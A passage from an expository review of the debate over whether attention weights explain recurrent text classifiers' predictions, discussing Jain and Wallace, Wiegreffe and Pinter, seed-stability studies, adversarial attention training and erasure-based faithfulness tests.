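Wiegreffe and Pinter object to how Jain and Wallace obtained their alternative weights. In a trained model, an attention module computes the weights, and its parameters are learned together with those of all the other layers. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from this module and adjusted them separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this removed the connection that made attention look explanatory, namely that the model had learned to weight those words. They conclude that nobody had yet shown a model that would produce the alternative weights. They then trained such models themselves, and the next section covers the results.

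Jain and Wallace concede that the attention module might score their alternative weights as unlikely. Bibal and colleagues quote a stronger objection from Ju and colleagues (2021), who argue that a model with manipulated weights is not a trained model and that the manipulation is therefore meaningless.

Changing the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed is informative because it shows how the decoder responds to different weights. The prediction changes when a few words are decisive and otherwise stays the same. This difference separates the two classes of the Diabetes data, which a meaningless procedure would be unlikely to do.

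The objection does succeed against one step in Jain and Wallace's reasoning. The model computed a high weight for "waste", but it never computed the high weight for "was" shown in the second heat map. The second map is therefore evidence about how much the original weights mattered, not an equally good account of the original prediction. Jain and Wallace treat the two maps as competing accounts when they say that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output.

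Bibal and colleagues also report a philosophical version of the objection, from Grimsley and colleagues (2020), who argue that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behaviour because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. Naim and Asher disagree in the case of transformers, and hold that efficient attention does play a causal role in the output. If Grimsley and colleagues are right, their argument counts equally against Jain and Wallace's test, which looks for causal influence, and against presenting a heat map as the cause of a prediction.

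### An explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter also reply that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". One explanation does not become false or meaningless because another exists. They say Jain and Wallace require a prediction to have only one correct explanation, or a few closely related ones, and that whether this requirement is reasonable depends on what "explanation" means.

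On one definition, an explanation is a plausible reconstruction of a decision that need not be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this definition to Rudin and to Mark Riedl, who values rationales that resemble the way people justify their past actions. Under this definition, alternative weights don't count against attention as an explanation, and only human readers can judge whether a heat map is plausible. But Rudin herself rejects this loose use of the word "explanation" and proposes that researchers call such reconstructions "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead.

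Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the demand for unique weights under a stricter definition of explanation. They write that if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, analysing attention does not reveal how the model gets from its inputs to its outputs. They connect this definition with Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which calls a model simulatable if a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. This standard is stricter than Jain and Wallace need, because they only need the claim that heavily weighted words are responsible for the output. The two LSTMs in Jain and Wallace's classifier have about 439,000 parameters between them, so nobody could work through it by hand even if its attention weights were unique.

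Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that attention offers partial transparency, because it gives an easily understood weighting of the hidden states. They have in mind what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Lipton's own discussion casts doubt on this, because he requires the inputs to be individually interpretable, and the inputs to the attention layer are hidden states that mix information from many words. He also warns that even the weights of a linear model can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or immunodeficiency.

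| What the heat map is meant to give | Do distant alternative weights refute it? |
|---|---|
| A reason that readers find convincing | No. Several reasons can convince. |
| A record of how the layer weighted the hidden states | No. The model never computed the alternatives. |
| The words on which the prediction depended | Often, unless the alternatives rest on other words that would suffice by themselves. |
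| A model that a person can work through in full | The question doesn't arise, since no LSTM of this size qualifies. |

Most of the disagreement concerns the third row, since Wiegreffe and Pinter's slogan is correct for the first two.

A recent legal application shows how easily a convincing explanation can be mistaken for an account of what a prediction depended on. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) present a system that predicts which statutes apply to a case and displays the most heavily weighted sentences as its explanation. They cite Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to defend this, and suggest that users can discard a predicted statute if its explanation makes no sense. That advice is sound only if the displayed sentences influenced the prediction, since otherwise an absurd sentence is no reason to reject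 the statute. Pawar and colleagues also checked how the predictions change without the highest-weighted sentences. Their system encodes each sentence separately, so a sentence's weight concerns that sentence alone, unlike a word's weight in a recurrent classifier.

Jain and Wallace argue that if several explanations are equally good, the model should highlight all of them. They accept that others may be satisfied with a model that gives one sufficient explanation. Ordinary training does not encourage a model to highlight every such explanation.

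The demand also has a strange consequence in a recurrent classifier with similar per-token logits. In "a dreadful little film", each position alone could produce a confident negative verdict, with a probability of a positive review between about 0.03 and 0.05. A heat map of every sufficient position would shade all four words, including "a". It would describe the decoder accurately, but a reader would learn almost nothing about the review from it.

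Showing users only one of several good explanations is also a problem, because something has to determine which one they see. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a similar difficulty, which it calls the Rashomon problem, for explanations that researchers compute after training, and concludes that even faithful explanations can be arbitrary. Attention weights are less arbitrary in one respect, since the model itself computes them, but users who see a single heat map still can't tell how many others would also have been good explanations.

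### Whether some bad explanations spoil the rest

If attention weights mislead on some texts but not others, it is unclear whether anyone should rely on them at all. Tutek and Šnajder cite Rudin for the view that even a small fraction of misleading explanations makes a model's other explanations untrustworthy. They describe Lipton as more forgiving, because he allows people to trust a model that makes mistakes if humans would also get those examples wrong.

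Rudin's and Lipton's original remarks do not quite oppose each other. Rudin is writing about a separate, simpler model that imitates a black box. She argues that if the imitation is right 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a user who cannot tell which ones has no grounds for trusting any of them. Lipton is writing about errors in predictions, not in explanations. He argues that people could comfortably hand a decision over to a model that is accurate where they are accurate and errs where they err, because they could expect to lose nothing by doing so.

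Lipton makes the more guarded claim that explanations produced after training can be useful even if they do not show exactly how a model works. He also warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, end up with ones that are plausible but misleading. He compares this to admissions decisions that people attribute to virtues such as leadership when the real reason is racial or gender discrimination. Rudin holds a similar view on this point.

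Rudin's argument needs some adjustment before it applies to attention. Attention weights are part of the classifier and do not imitate it, so they have no rate of agreement with it. Her reasoning about the user still applies. A doctor who sees heat maps for a hundred discharge summaries has the same difficulty if only some of the maps are informative and nothing shows which. But developers can partly distinguish them by running Jain and Wallace's search on each text or inspecting the per-token logits. The conclusion that no heat map deserves trust follows only if nobody runs either check.

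Rudin criticizes attention maps more directly. She shows two maps for one picture, the first as evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and the second as evidence that it contains a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Such maps show which parts of the input a network attends to, but not how it uses them. The problem is even clearer in a binary text classifier, which computes one set of weights for both classes, so the same shading would accompany a positive or a negative prediction.

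She recommends using models that are interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg caution against assuming that attention qualifies because its weights are part of the model. They treat inherent interpretability as a claim that needs the same testing as any other explanation, and they cite attention as a mechanism that researchers had too readily considered inherently interpretable.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

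Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers are wrong to treat the faithfulness of attention as a yes-or-no question. An explanation approximates a model's reasoning and loses information, so the two will always diverge on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one, for attention or for any other method. They expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found, and ask researchers to work out when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

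They suggest grading a method by the models and tasks for which it is adequate, or by the regions of the input space, down to single texts, for which it is adequate. As an example of the first, they give a method that fails on question answering but works for the sentiment of film reviews. For attention, the evidence shows the opposite pattern. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that altering the learned weights does little when the input is a single text but significantly degrades performance on tasks that involve a second text. The Diabetes results illustrate the second kind of grading, since the answer differs between two classes within one model.

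Later authors have mostly moved in this direction. In *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (AIhub, 2020), a summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter caution against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encourage researchers to draw separate conclusions for each task. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites studies in which the faithfulness of word-importance measures depends on both the task and the model. It treats this as a weakness, because a method that must be revalidated every time is less general than its users hoped.

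Jacovi and Goldberg's criticism applies better to Jain and Wallace's title than to their data. A histogram of maximum JSDs over a test set is already a graded result, and Jain and Wallace propose using the measure to indicate how reliable attention weights are for a given text. For "a dreadful little film", the maximum JSD would be about 0.07 if one word were decisive and about 0.59 if the logits were similar. A developer could print this number beside each heat map.

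If the search was thorough, a low value would mean that the weights could not change much without changing the prediction. A high value would be harder to interpret, because the alternative weights might highlight another good reason for the prediction, or a single reason might be spread across the hidden states of the whole text. Distinguishing these cases would require measuring how much each hidden state still reflects its own word.

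## Whether training would ever produce the alternative weights

Jain and Wallace's optimiser could move the weight to "was" in one review and to "film" in the next, without any rule connecting the two choices. A trained model has far less freedom, because a single attention module with fixed parameters produces the weights for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore looked for complete models whose own attention modules assign different weights across a whole test set while making nearly the same predictions.

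Jain and Wallace applied their alternative weights to the same model as the original ones, whereas a newly trained model has its own hidden states and decoder. If the new model matches the base model's predictions with different attention weights, this shows that another model can reach the same predictions in another way. The base model's heat map may still describe the base model correctly.

On a poster for the same work, Wiegreffe and Pinter list three expectations if attention is a faithful explanation. Good performance should require attention, trained models that make similar predictions should have similar attention, and the weights should be useful even to a network that processes each word without its context. They tested these expectations on the base model with additive scoring.

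### Training with uniform weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the tasks require attention at all by training models with every attention weight fixed at $1/T$. The decoder in these models receives the average of the hidden states, and the rest of the network learns as usual. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |
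| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and drop AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their later tests. They keep SST as a borderline case, although it loses barely more performance without learned attention than 20 Newsgroups does.

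A task may not need attention even though a particular model relies on it. When Tutek and Šnajder made the weights uniform after training, F1 on IMDB fell by 10.0 points, compared with 2.3 points for the model trained with uniform weights from the start. Their LSTM was slightly larger, so the comparison is not exact, but changing the weights after training also caused the bigger loss on the other five datasets. A network trained with attention learns hidden states that fit its own weights, while one that never has unequal weights can learn hidden states that work well in a plain average, as Sun and Lu's classifiers did with nearly equal weights. The small losses on AG News are a good reason not to use that dataset to settle the dispute, but they provide little evidence about whether a given heat map is faithful.

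### Variation between random seeds

The outcome of training a neural network depends partly on the random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the parameters' starting values. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same classifier with eight different seeds and measured how far the resulting attention weights were from the base model's. Of all their tests, this one comes closest to showing what ordinary training would produce, because nothing in the procedure pushes the weights apart.

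On SST the weights changed surprisingly little between random seeds, but on Diabetes they varied widely for summaries without the diagnosis code. Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights very different from the originals for these summaries. Wiegreffe and Pinter consider that finding less impressive if retraining alone changes the weights so much.

This weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence but does little to show that the heat maps are good explanations. By the standard on Wiegreffe and Pinter's poster, weights that vary between models with similar predictions may be bad explanations. A doctor who looks at a heat map probably wants to know what in the summary supports the prediction, and would not expect the answer to depend on a random seed, even if each heat map describes only the model that produced it.

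Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, take this more pessimistic view. They hold that if a model performs well, the factors behind a decision should be roughly the same whatever the seed. For each dataset, they trained ten attention classifiers with bidirectional LSTMs and ten with convolutional networks, which compute each hidden state from a short window of words. They counted the top fifth of the words as important, and on average 40 to 60% of these differed between seeds. Two random selections of that size would differ in about 80% of their members, so the models agreed more than chance, but far too little to treat one model's most important words as typical.

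Their results match Wiegreffe and Pinter's on which datasets are stable, with SST near one extreme and Diabetes at the other. The LSTMs were somewhat less stable than the convolutional networks. Gradients and LIME also gave different explanations for different seeds, so the problem is not limited to attention.

Madhyastha and Jain reduced the variation by repeatedly averaging a model's parameters during training. In one comparison, this reduced the divergence between the models' attention weights by about 60%, and the LSTM's accuracy on IMDB rose from 89.1% to 90.2%. But greater agreement doesn't necessarily make the weights more faithful explanations. Averaging may lead every training run to a similar solution, and the attention weights in that solution could still be a poor guide to which words the model relied on.

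Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, also regard instability across seeds as an obstacle to faithfulness, and they propose replacement weights for recurrent classifiers and transformers. The new weights must give nearly the original prediction, keep most of the top-ranked words, and be stable, meaning that a small disturbance to the weights must not change the prediction much. Ideally, Hu and colleagues want this to hold for disturbances of any size. The prediction would then be the same whatever the weights were, which Jain and Wallace count against attention. Stability under small disturbances is a reasonable aim, but their definition favors predictions that are insensitive to the weights, and a heat map is informative only if the weights affect the prediction.

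### A trained adversary

Different seeds show how much attention varies by accident. To see how much it can vary on purpose, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model, the adversary, to copy the base model's predictions with different attention weights. For each text $i$, with subscripts $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the base model, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)} = \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y_a^{(i)}, \hat y_b^{(i)}\big) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\alpha_a^{(i)} \,\|\, \alpha_b^{(i)}\big]$$

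Training minimises this sum, which penalises differences between the predictions, rewards differences between the weights, and does not include the true labels. The number $\lambda$ sets how much a difference between the weights counts relative to a difference between the predictions. At $\lambda = 0.001$, for example, a KL divergence of 5 offsets a TVD of 0.005.

Wiegreffe and Pinter use KL divergence in the loss but report their results as Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). KL has no upper limit, and it grows fastest when the adversary gives a lot of weight to a word that gets almost none from the base model. The loss therefore favours adversaries that concentrate their attention on such words.

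For each dataset, the next table shows the adversary with the highest F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4.

| Dataset | Base F1 | Adversary F1 | Average TVD | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

On IMDB, one set of parameters produced attention weights substantially different from the base model's for more than 4,000 unseen reviews. The predicted probabilities differed from the base model's by only 1.4 percentage points on average, and F1 was as good. This answers the complaint that nobody had shown a model that would produce alternative weights.

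Pushing the weights further apart lowers F1 more on some datasets than on others. On IMDB, F1 was still 0.905 at a JSD of 0.615 and fell only to 0.885 at 0.691, which is almost the maximum JSD. On Diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646. The effect appeared earliest for positive Diabetes summaries, where predictions seem to depend on a few words.

SST is unusual because its attention weights changed least between seeds, even though very different weights can give almost the same predictions. An adversary with $\lambda = 0$, which only copies predictions, had an average TVD of 0.032, while one with a JSD of 0.623 had a TVD of 0.038. Ordinary training can evidently arrive at similar weights repeatedly even when the task hardly requires them. The results on this dataset are also erratic. When $\lambda$ rose from 0.00052 to 0.000525, the JSD jumped from 0.150 to 0.514, so small differences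 between single adversaries mean little.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the overall pattern supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They add that Jain and Wallace's search greatly exaggerates the effect, since weights optimised separately for each text reach larger distances at a smaller TVD. None of the adversaries in the table meets Jain and Wallace's TVD limit of 0.01, even on average. But that limit is very strict for a separately trained model. On IMDB, even the adversary that only copied predictions missed it, with a TVD of 0.011.

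"Attention is not not Explanation" gives the example of a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". Jain and Wallace's method moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, whereas the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each. Every version rated the review positive with a probability above 0.998. When the model is this confident, an unchanged probability is weak evidence that the weights do not matter.

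### Weights as a guide for a simpler network

An adversary can copy predictions well even if its attention weights fall on uninformative words, because the LSTM spreads information between positions. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore checked whether the weights are still useful once this spreading is impossible. They replaced the LSTM with a small layer that processes each embedding separately, and they took the attention weights $\alpha^{*}_t$ from another source:

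$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha^{*}_t \tanh(W e_t + b)$$

Wiegreffe and Pinter freeze the weights $\alpha^{*}_t$ during training and testing, and train only the network's other parameters. If the weights favour informative words, the network should classify well. For comparison, they also train the network with learned attention weights.

| Source of the weights (F1) | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
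|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the simple network performed better with the base model's weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDB, the base model's weights brought its score to 0.905, level with the full LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the weights contain some measure of word importance that does not depend on the model. This is the best evidence in their paper that trained attention is not arbitrary. However, the simple network benefits indirectly from context, because the weights came from an LSTM that had processed the whole text. That LSTM could, for instance, have given "good" a low weight after "not".

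The adversary's weights did worse than uniform ones on SST and IMDB, which means they steered the network away from useful words. These adversaries all used $\lambda = 0.001$, so the IMDB score of 0.700 comes from the model with a JSD of 0.615, not the closer one with 0.405. On Diabetes, the adversary was already a poor copy, with an F1 of 0.690. The loss also partly explains the poor scores. If the base model gives informative words high weights, rewarding the adversary for weighting the words with low weights will tend to select uninformative ones.

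A low score also does not prove that the adversary's weights misdescribe the adversary. The adversary may base its prediction on the hidden state at "was", while the guided network receives only that word's embedding. The guided network measures how much the weights reveal about words. Readers of a heat map care about this, but it is not the same as faithfulness to the model that produced the weights.

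On Anemia, the adversary's weights were as useful as the base model's, at 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this outlier to the dataset, in which most summaries are positive and a handful of words strongly indicate the positive ones, making helpful weights hard to replace. The adversary consequently stayed closer to the base model, at a JSD of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere. That difference seems too small to explain the gap between 0.932 on Anemia and 0.700 on IMDB. Possibly a summary of some 2,000 words contains several good indications of the diagnosis, and the adversary put its weight on different ones. Inspecting the words it weights most heavily would show which explanation is right.

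These tests support Jain and Wallace's claim that very different weights can accompany the same predictions, even within one consistently trained model. But such weights usually contain less usable information about words than those from ordinary training, so they rarely explain the text as well.

### Objections to the adversary test

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversary experiment with JSD in place of KL in the loss, but they draw few conclusions from it. They point out that the adversary learns from the base model's predictions rather than the labels, so training pushes it to make the same mistakes. A model that makes the same mistakes probably relies on similar patterns in the data and ends up with similar attention. The experiment would then understate how much attention can vary among models that do the task equally well.

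Wiegreffe and Pinter's figures fit this suspicion. With $\lambda = 0$ the loss has no term for the attention weights, yet on IMDB the weights ended up at a JSD of only 0.043 from the base model's. Some imitation is unavoidable, however, because the dispute is about weights that leave the predictions unchanged. The objection is a good reason to doubt that distant weights are as hard to reach as the test suggests, but it does not weaken the evidence from the adversaries that reached them despite the bias.

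Tutek and Šnajder also object that an adversary with a high JSD may have found other useful words. The guided network partly answers this objection. On IMDB, the adversary's weights help the network less than uniform weights do, so they can hardly mark a second set of useful words, though they may do so on Anemia.

The adversary was not trained to hide anything in either case. But Tutek and Šnajder note, citing Pruthi and colleagues (2019), that developers can deliberately train a model to shift attention away from words it relies on while keeping its accuracy.

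### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The adversary and the base model make nearly the same predictions but yield different explanations. Such pairs are common in machine learning. Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and reports that equally good models often assign importance to different input features.

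*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measures how often this happens across 24 datasets, mostly tables of numerical features. It compares models only on cases where they make the same prediction, using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from individual features. Across 93,510 comparisons between four tree-based models and a linear one, the rank correlation of the contributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. At least one of the three most important features differed in 76.8% of cases. For defendants whom both models rated as likely to reoffend, prior convictions made the largest contribution in one model and age did in the other.

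Thackshanaramana attributes most of the disagreement to differences between types of model, but the result closest to the seed tests is for pairs of neural networks. Their average correlation was 0.552, and 34.4% of the pairs fell below 0.5, compared with 6.7% of pairs of linear models. Neural networks trained on the same data disagreed about as often as the mixed group of trees and linear models did.

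In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of chance in training. They trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. Within each pool, they varied only the starting parameters, only the order of the training examples, only dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), or all three. They then compared the most important features of pairs of models that predicted the same class. Different starting parameters generally produced the least overlap, most clearly on the tabular data. This fits Tutek and Šnajder's experience with the starting values of the query.

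Models with similar accuracy could still make different predictions. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, average accuracy stayed between 85.7% and 86.8% across all these conditions, but for up to about half the test images, at least two of the near-best models chose different classes.

Of the 2026 studies, only Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, deals with text classification in the ordinary sense. They trained 200 transformers per task with different seeds, kept those with equivalent accuracy, and chose texts on which all the remaining models agreed. They explained the models' outputs using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network and gives every word a relevance score. They then correlated each model's scores with the average of the others.

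In one artificial task, every ten-word sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the class. The models' explanations agreed almost perfectly. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Accuracy remained perfect, but the correlation between explanations for that class fell to about 0.7. Even this figure probably overstates how much the models agreed on which words mattered, because they tended to give higher scores to words at the beginning and end of a sentence, whatever those words were.

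The variation between seeds on Diabetes may have the same cause. A summary without the diagnosis code resembles a sentence without "John", so the words that receive the weight can depend on the seed. Similarly, Loncour and colleagues found that in real texts, explanations were more stable for abstracts in astrophysics and number theory, which have distinctive vocabularies, than for press articles that the models had to classify as information or opinion.

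None of these three studies tested recurrent text classifiers or compared attention weights directly. The evidence for recurrent models still comes from older work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, Madhyastha and Jain, and Hu and colleagues. The newer results make it less likely that the variation found in that work is specific to LSTMs.

When explanations disagree, it remains unclear whether the models or the explanations are at fault. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) assumes that accurate models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network use comparable features, so it treats disagreement between nine seeds as evidence against the explanation method. Madhyastha and Jain make a similar assumption about models trained from scratch, but it is harder to defend there because those models do not share a starting point. If the models rely on different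 words, their heat maps should differ.

Thackshanaramana proposes checking an explanation by averaging the rank correlations between several models' explanations of the same case. A further model agreed with the explanation 89.2% of the time when the average exceeded 0.7, but only 34.1% when it was below 0.5. Developers could do the same with heat maps from models trained with different seeds. A high average would suggest that the shaded words matter for the task and are not an accident of one training run. But a model that classifies a text in an unusual way would get a low average even if its heat map were faithful.

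## How faithfulness is measured

Heat maps that agree across several models probably mark words that matter for the task, but faithfulness concerns how one model processed one text. Nobody can read this directly from the network, so researchers change the words, the hidden states or the attention weights, and check whether the original attention weights would have led a reader to expect the effect on the output. The choice of what to change matters in a recurrent classifier because deleting the word "waste" removes it from every hidden state, while erasing only the hidden state at "waste" leaves traces of the word at other positions.

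### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two scores for the importance of each word. For the gradient score, they computed how fast the output changes as a word's embedding is scaled up or down, and took the absolute value. They held the attention weights fixed, so the score measures a word's effect at the attention levels shown in the heat map. For the leave-one-out score, they deleted the word, ran the whole model again, and recorded the total variation distance (TVD) between the original and new predictions.

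They then measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{T(T-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of word pairs that both scores put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that just over 68% of the pairs are in the same order, and a $\tau$ of 0.65 means just over 82%.

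The table gives the average correlation with the attention weights for each class. The averaging encoder is Jain and Wallace's model without recurrence.

| Dataset | Gradients, recurrent | Gradients, averaging | Leave-one-out, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDB | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
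| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |

The correlations for the recurrent model are weak, but most texts show one. On each measure, at least 98% of the IMDB reviews had a statistically significant correlation. Jain and Wallace note that significance depends largely on length, since a long text has enough words to make even a weak correlation significant.

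The high figures for the averaging encoder follow partly from arithmetic. In that model, a word affects only its own hidden state, so with the attention held fixed its gradient is $\alpha_t$ times a factor for the word. Deleting a word has a similar effect. The softmax divides the deleted word's share among the others in proportion to their weights, and the final logit changes by

$$z_{-t} - z = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(z - z_t)$$

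Without recurrence, both importance scores tend to rise with a word's attention weight. In a recurrent model, a word also affects the output through the hidden states at other positions, each with its own weight, so the word's importance is less closely related to its own attention weight. The difference between the two encoders is good evidence that recurrence weakens this relationship.

Kendall's $\tau$ can be low even when attention and gradients agree on the most important words. Most words in a review hardly matter and their order is close to arbitrary, yet they make up most of the pairs that $\tau$ counts. Suppose attention and gradients agree exactly on the five most important words in a 100-word text but rank the other 95 in unrelated orders. Of the 4,950 pairs, only the 485 that include a top word agree systematically, so $\tau$ is about 0.10. For a text of 115 words, the average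 length in 20 Newsgroups, it is 0.085. The measured correlations of 0.08 and 0.13 could therefore come from heat maps that pick out the right handful of words.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge this shortcoming but give two reasons to think noise is not the whole explanation. First, noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet on average that correlation is over 0.2 higher than the correlation of either measure with attention. Second, noise should also affect the averaging encoder, yet the correlation between its attention weights and leave-one-out scores is about 0.375 higher than in the recurrent model.

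Neither reason is conclusive. Gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure a word's effect on the same output, so they can agree even about words with tiny effects, while the order of the tiny attention weights is arbitrary. In the averaging encoder, the shared factor $\alpha_t$ keeps the unimportant words in order too. Jain and Wallace concede that attention may agree with the other scores only on the top few words. Testing this would require choosing how many words count as the top and comparing rankings of sets that don't contain the same words.

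The comparison also assumes that gradients and leave-one-out scores are good measures of importance, though Jain and Wallace explicitly decline to treat them as ground truth. If a review calls a film "dull" and "overlong" and either word is enough for a negative prediction, deleting one changes little, so both get low leave-one-out scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that gradients measure the response to an infinitesimal change, while people usually want to know what would happen without the word. The two match only if the model is close to linear between the inputs with and without the word.

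Two tests can give conflicting results, as they do on the Diabetes data. Summaries with the diagnosis code did well in the search for alternative weights, but their attention weights correlate less with gradients (0.38) than those of summaries without the code (0.47).

### Erasing hidden states until the decision changes

A less demanding question is whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states, regardless of what information those states carry about the words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this by setting some attention weights to zero and rescaling the others to sum to one. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum $s$ would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training.

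Serrano and Smith used four datasets with five or ten classes: Yahoo Answers questions labelled by topic, and Amazon, Yelp and IMDB reviews labelled by rating. The IMDB reviews have ten possible ratings, so this dataset differs from the two-class one in the other experiments. Their flat networks have a single attention layer over words, like the base model. Their hierarchical networks combine words into sentences and sentences into a document, and Serrano and Smith tested only the attention over sentences. Each kind of network had three versions: one with a bidirectional recurrent network, one with a convolutional network in which each position sees at most two neighbours on either side, and one with no encoder.

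The simplest test was to erase one position and check whether the model's predicted class changed. The table gives the percentage of test texts for which it changed in the flat networks.

| Dataset | Recurrent, highest weight erased | Recurrent, random weight erased | No encoder, highest weight erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.3 | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| IMDB | 14.6 | 0.2 | 27.9 |
| Amazon | 7.9 | 1.1 | 27.3 |
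| Yelp | 8.3 | 0.6 | 15.5 |

The highest attention weight clearly matters more than a random one, which counts in favour of attention. Still, removing the position with the highest weight leaves at least 85% of the recurrent model's decisions unchanged. The results for hierarchical recurrent networks were similar, with 9 to 14% of decisions changing, although these networks usually attend to ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the relevant information is often spread over the document. For example, several sentences of a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

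Serrano and Smith erased hidden states one after another until the classifier's decision changed. If attention ranks the hidden states well, erasing them from the highest weight down should change the decision quickly. Finding the smallest set whose erasure changes the decision would require trying every subset, so they compared the attention order with three others: a random order, one ranked by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and one ranked by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

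The attention order often did better than the random order but clearly worse than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision sooner than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order was sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. Ordering by the product of gradient and attention weight often did slightly better than ordering by gradient alone. The gradient order's advantage appears mainly when several positions must be erased. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing only the top position by gradient changed fewer decisions than erasing only the top position by attention.

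For a binary classifier, the decomposition into per-token logits explains these results. The derivative of the final logit with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $z_t$, apart from the constant $b$, which is the same at every position. The gradient order is thus an order by per-token logit, exactly the quantity that a heat map omits. Once a set of positions $R$ is gone, the sign of the new logit depends only on

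$$\sum_{t \notin R} \alpha_t z_t$$

In a binary classifier with $b=0$, erasing the positions with the largest $\alpha_t z_t$ in the predicted direction first always changes this sign with the fewest erasures. Ordering by attention alone is optimal only if the per-token logits $z_t$ happen not to change the ranking. Serrano and Smith do not claim that any of their orders is optimal.

The same formula shows why some decisions change so late. In the version of "a dreadful little film" where all four logits are near −3, erasing "dreadful" raises the probability of a positive review only from 0.034 to 0.047, and no further erasure can make the verdict positive. In the version with one decisive word, erasing "dreadful" raises the probability from 0.032 to 0.49, and erasing "film" as well makes the verdict positive.

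Flat recurrent networks often kept their decisions until a large fraction of the positions had been removed, even though most of the texts are long and the tasks have at least five classes. Convolutional networks changed their decisions much sooner, and flat networks without an encoder sooner still. In the models without an encoder, attention identified the important positions about as well as the gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent networks learn to spread the information from a few words over many hidden states.

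Erasure at the attention layer can't show that a word is unimportant. Serrano and Smith also define importance as the ability to change the predicted class. This suits classification but would be too crude for translation, where almost any change could alter the output.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

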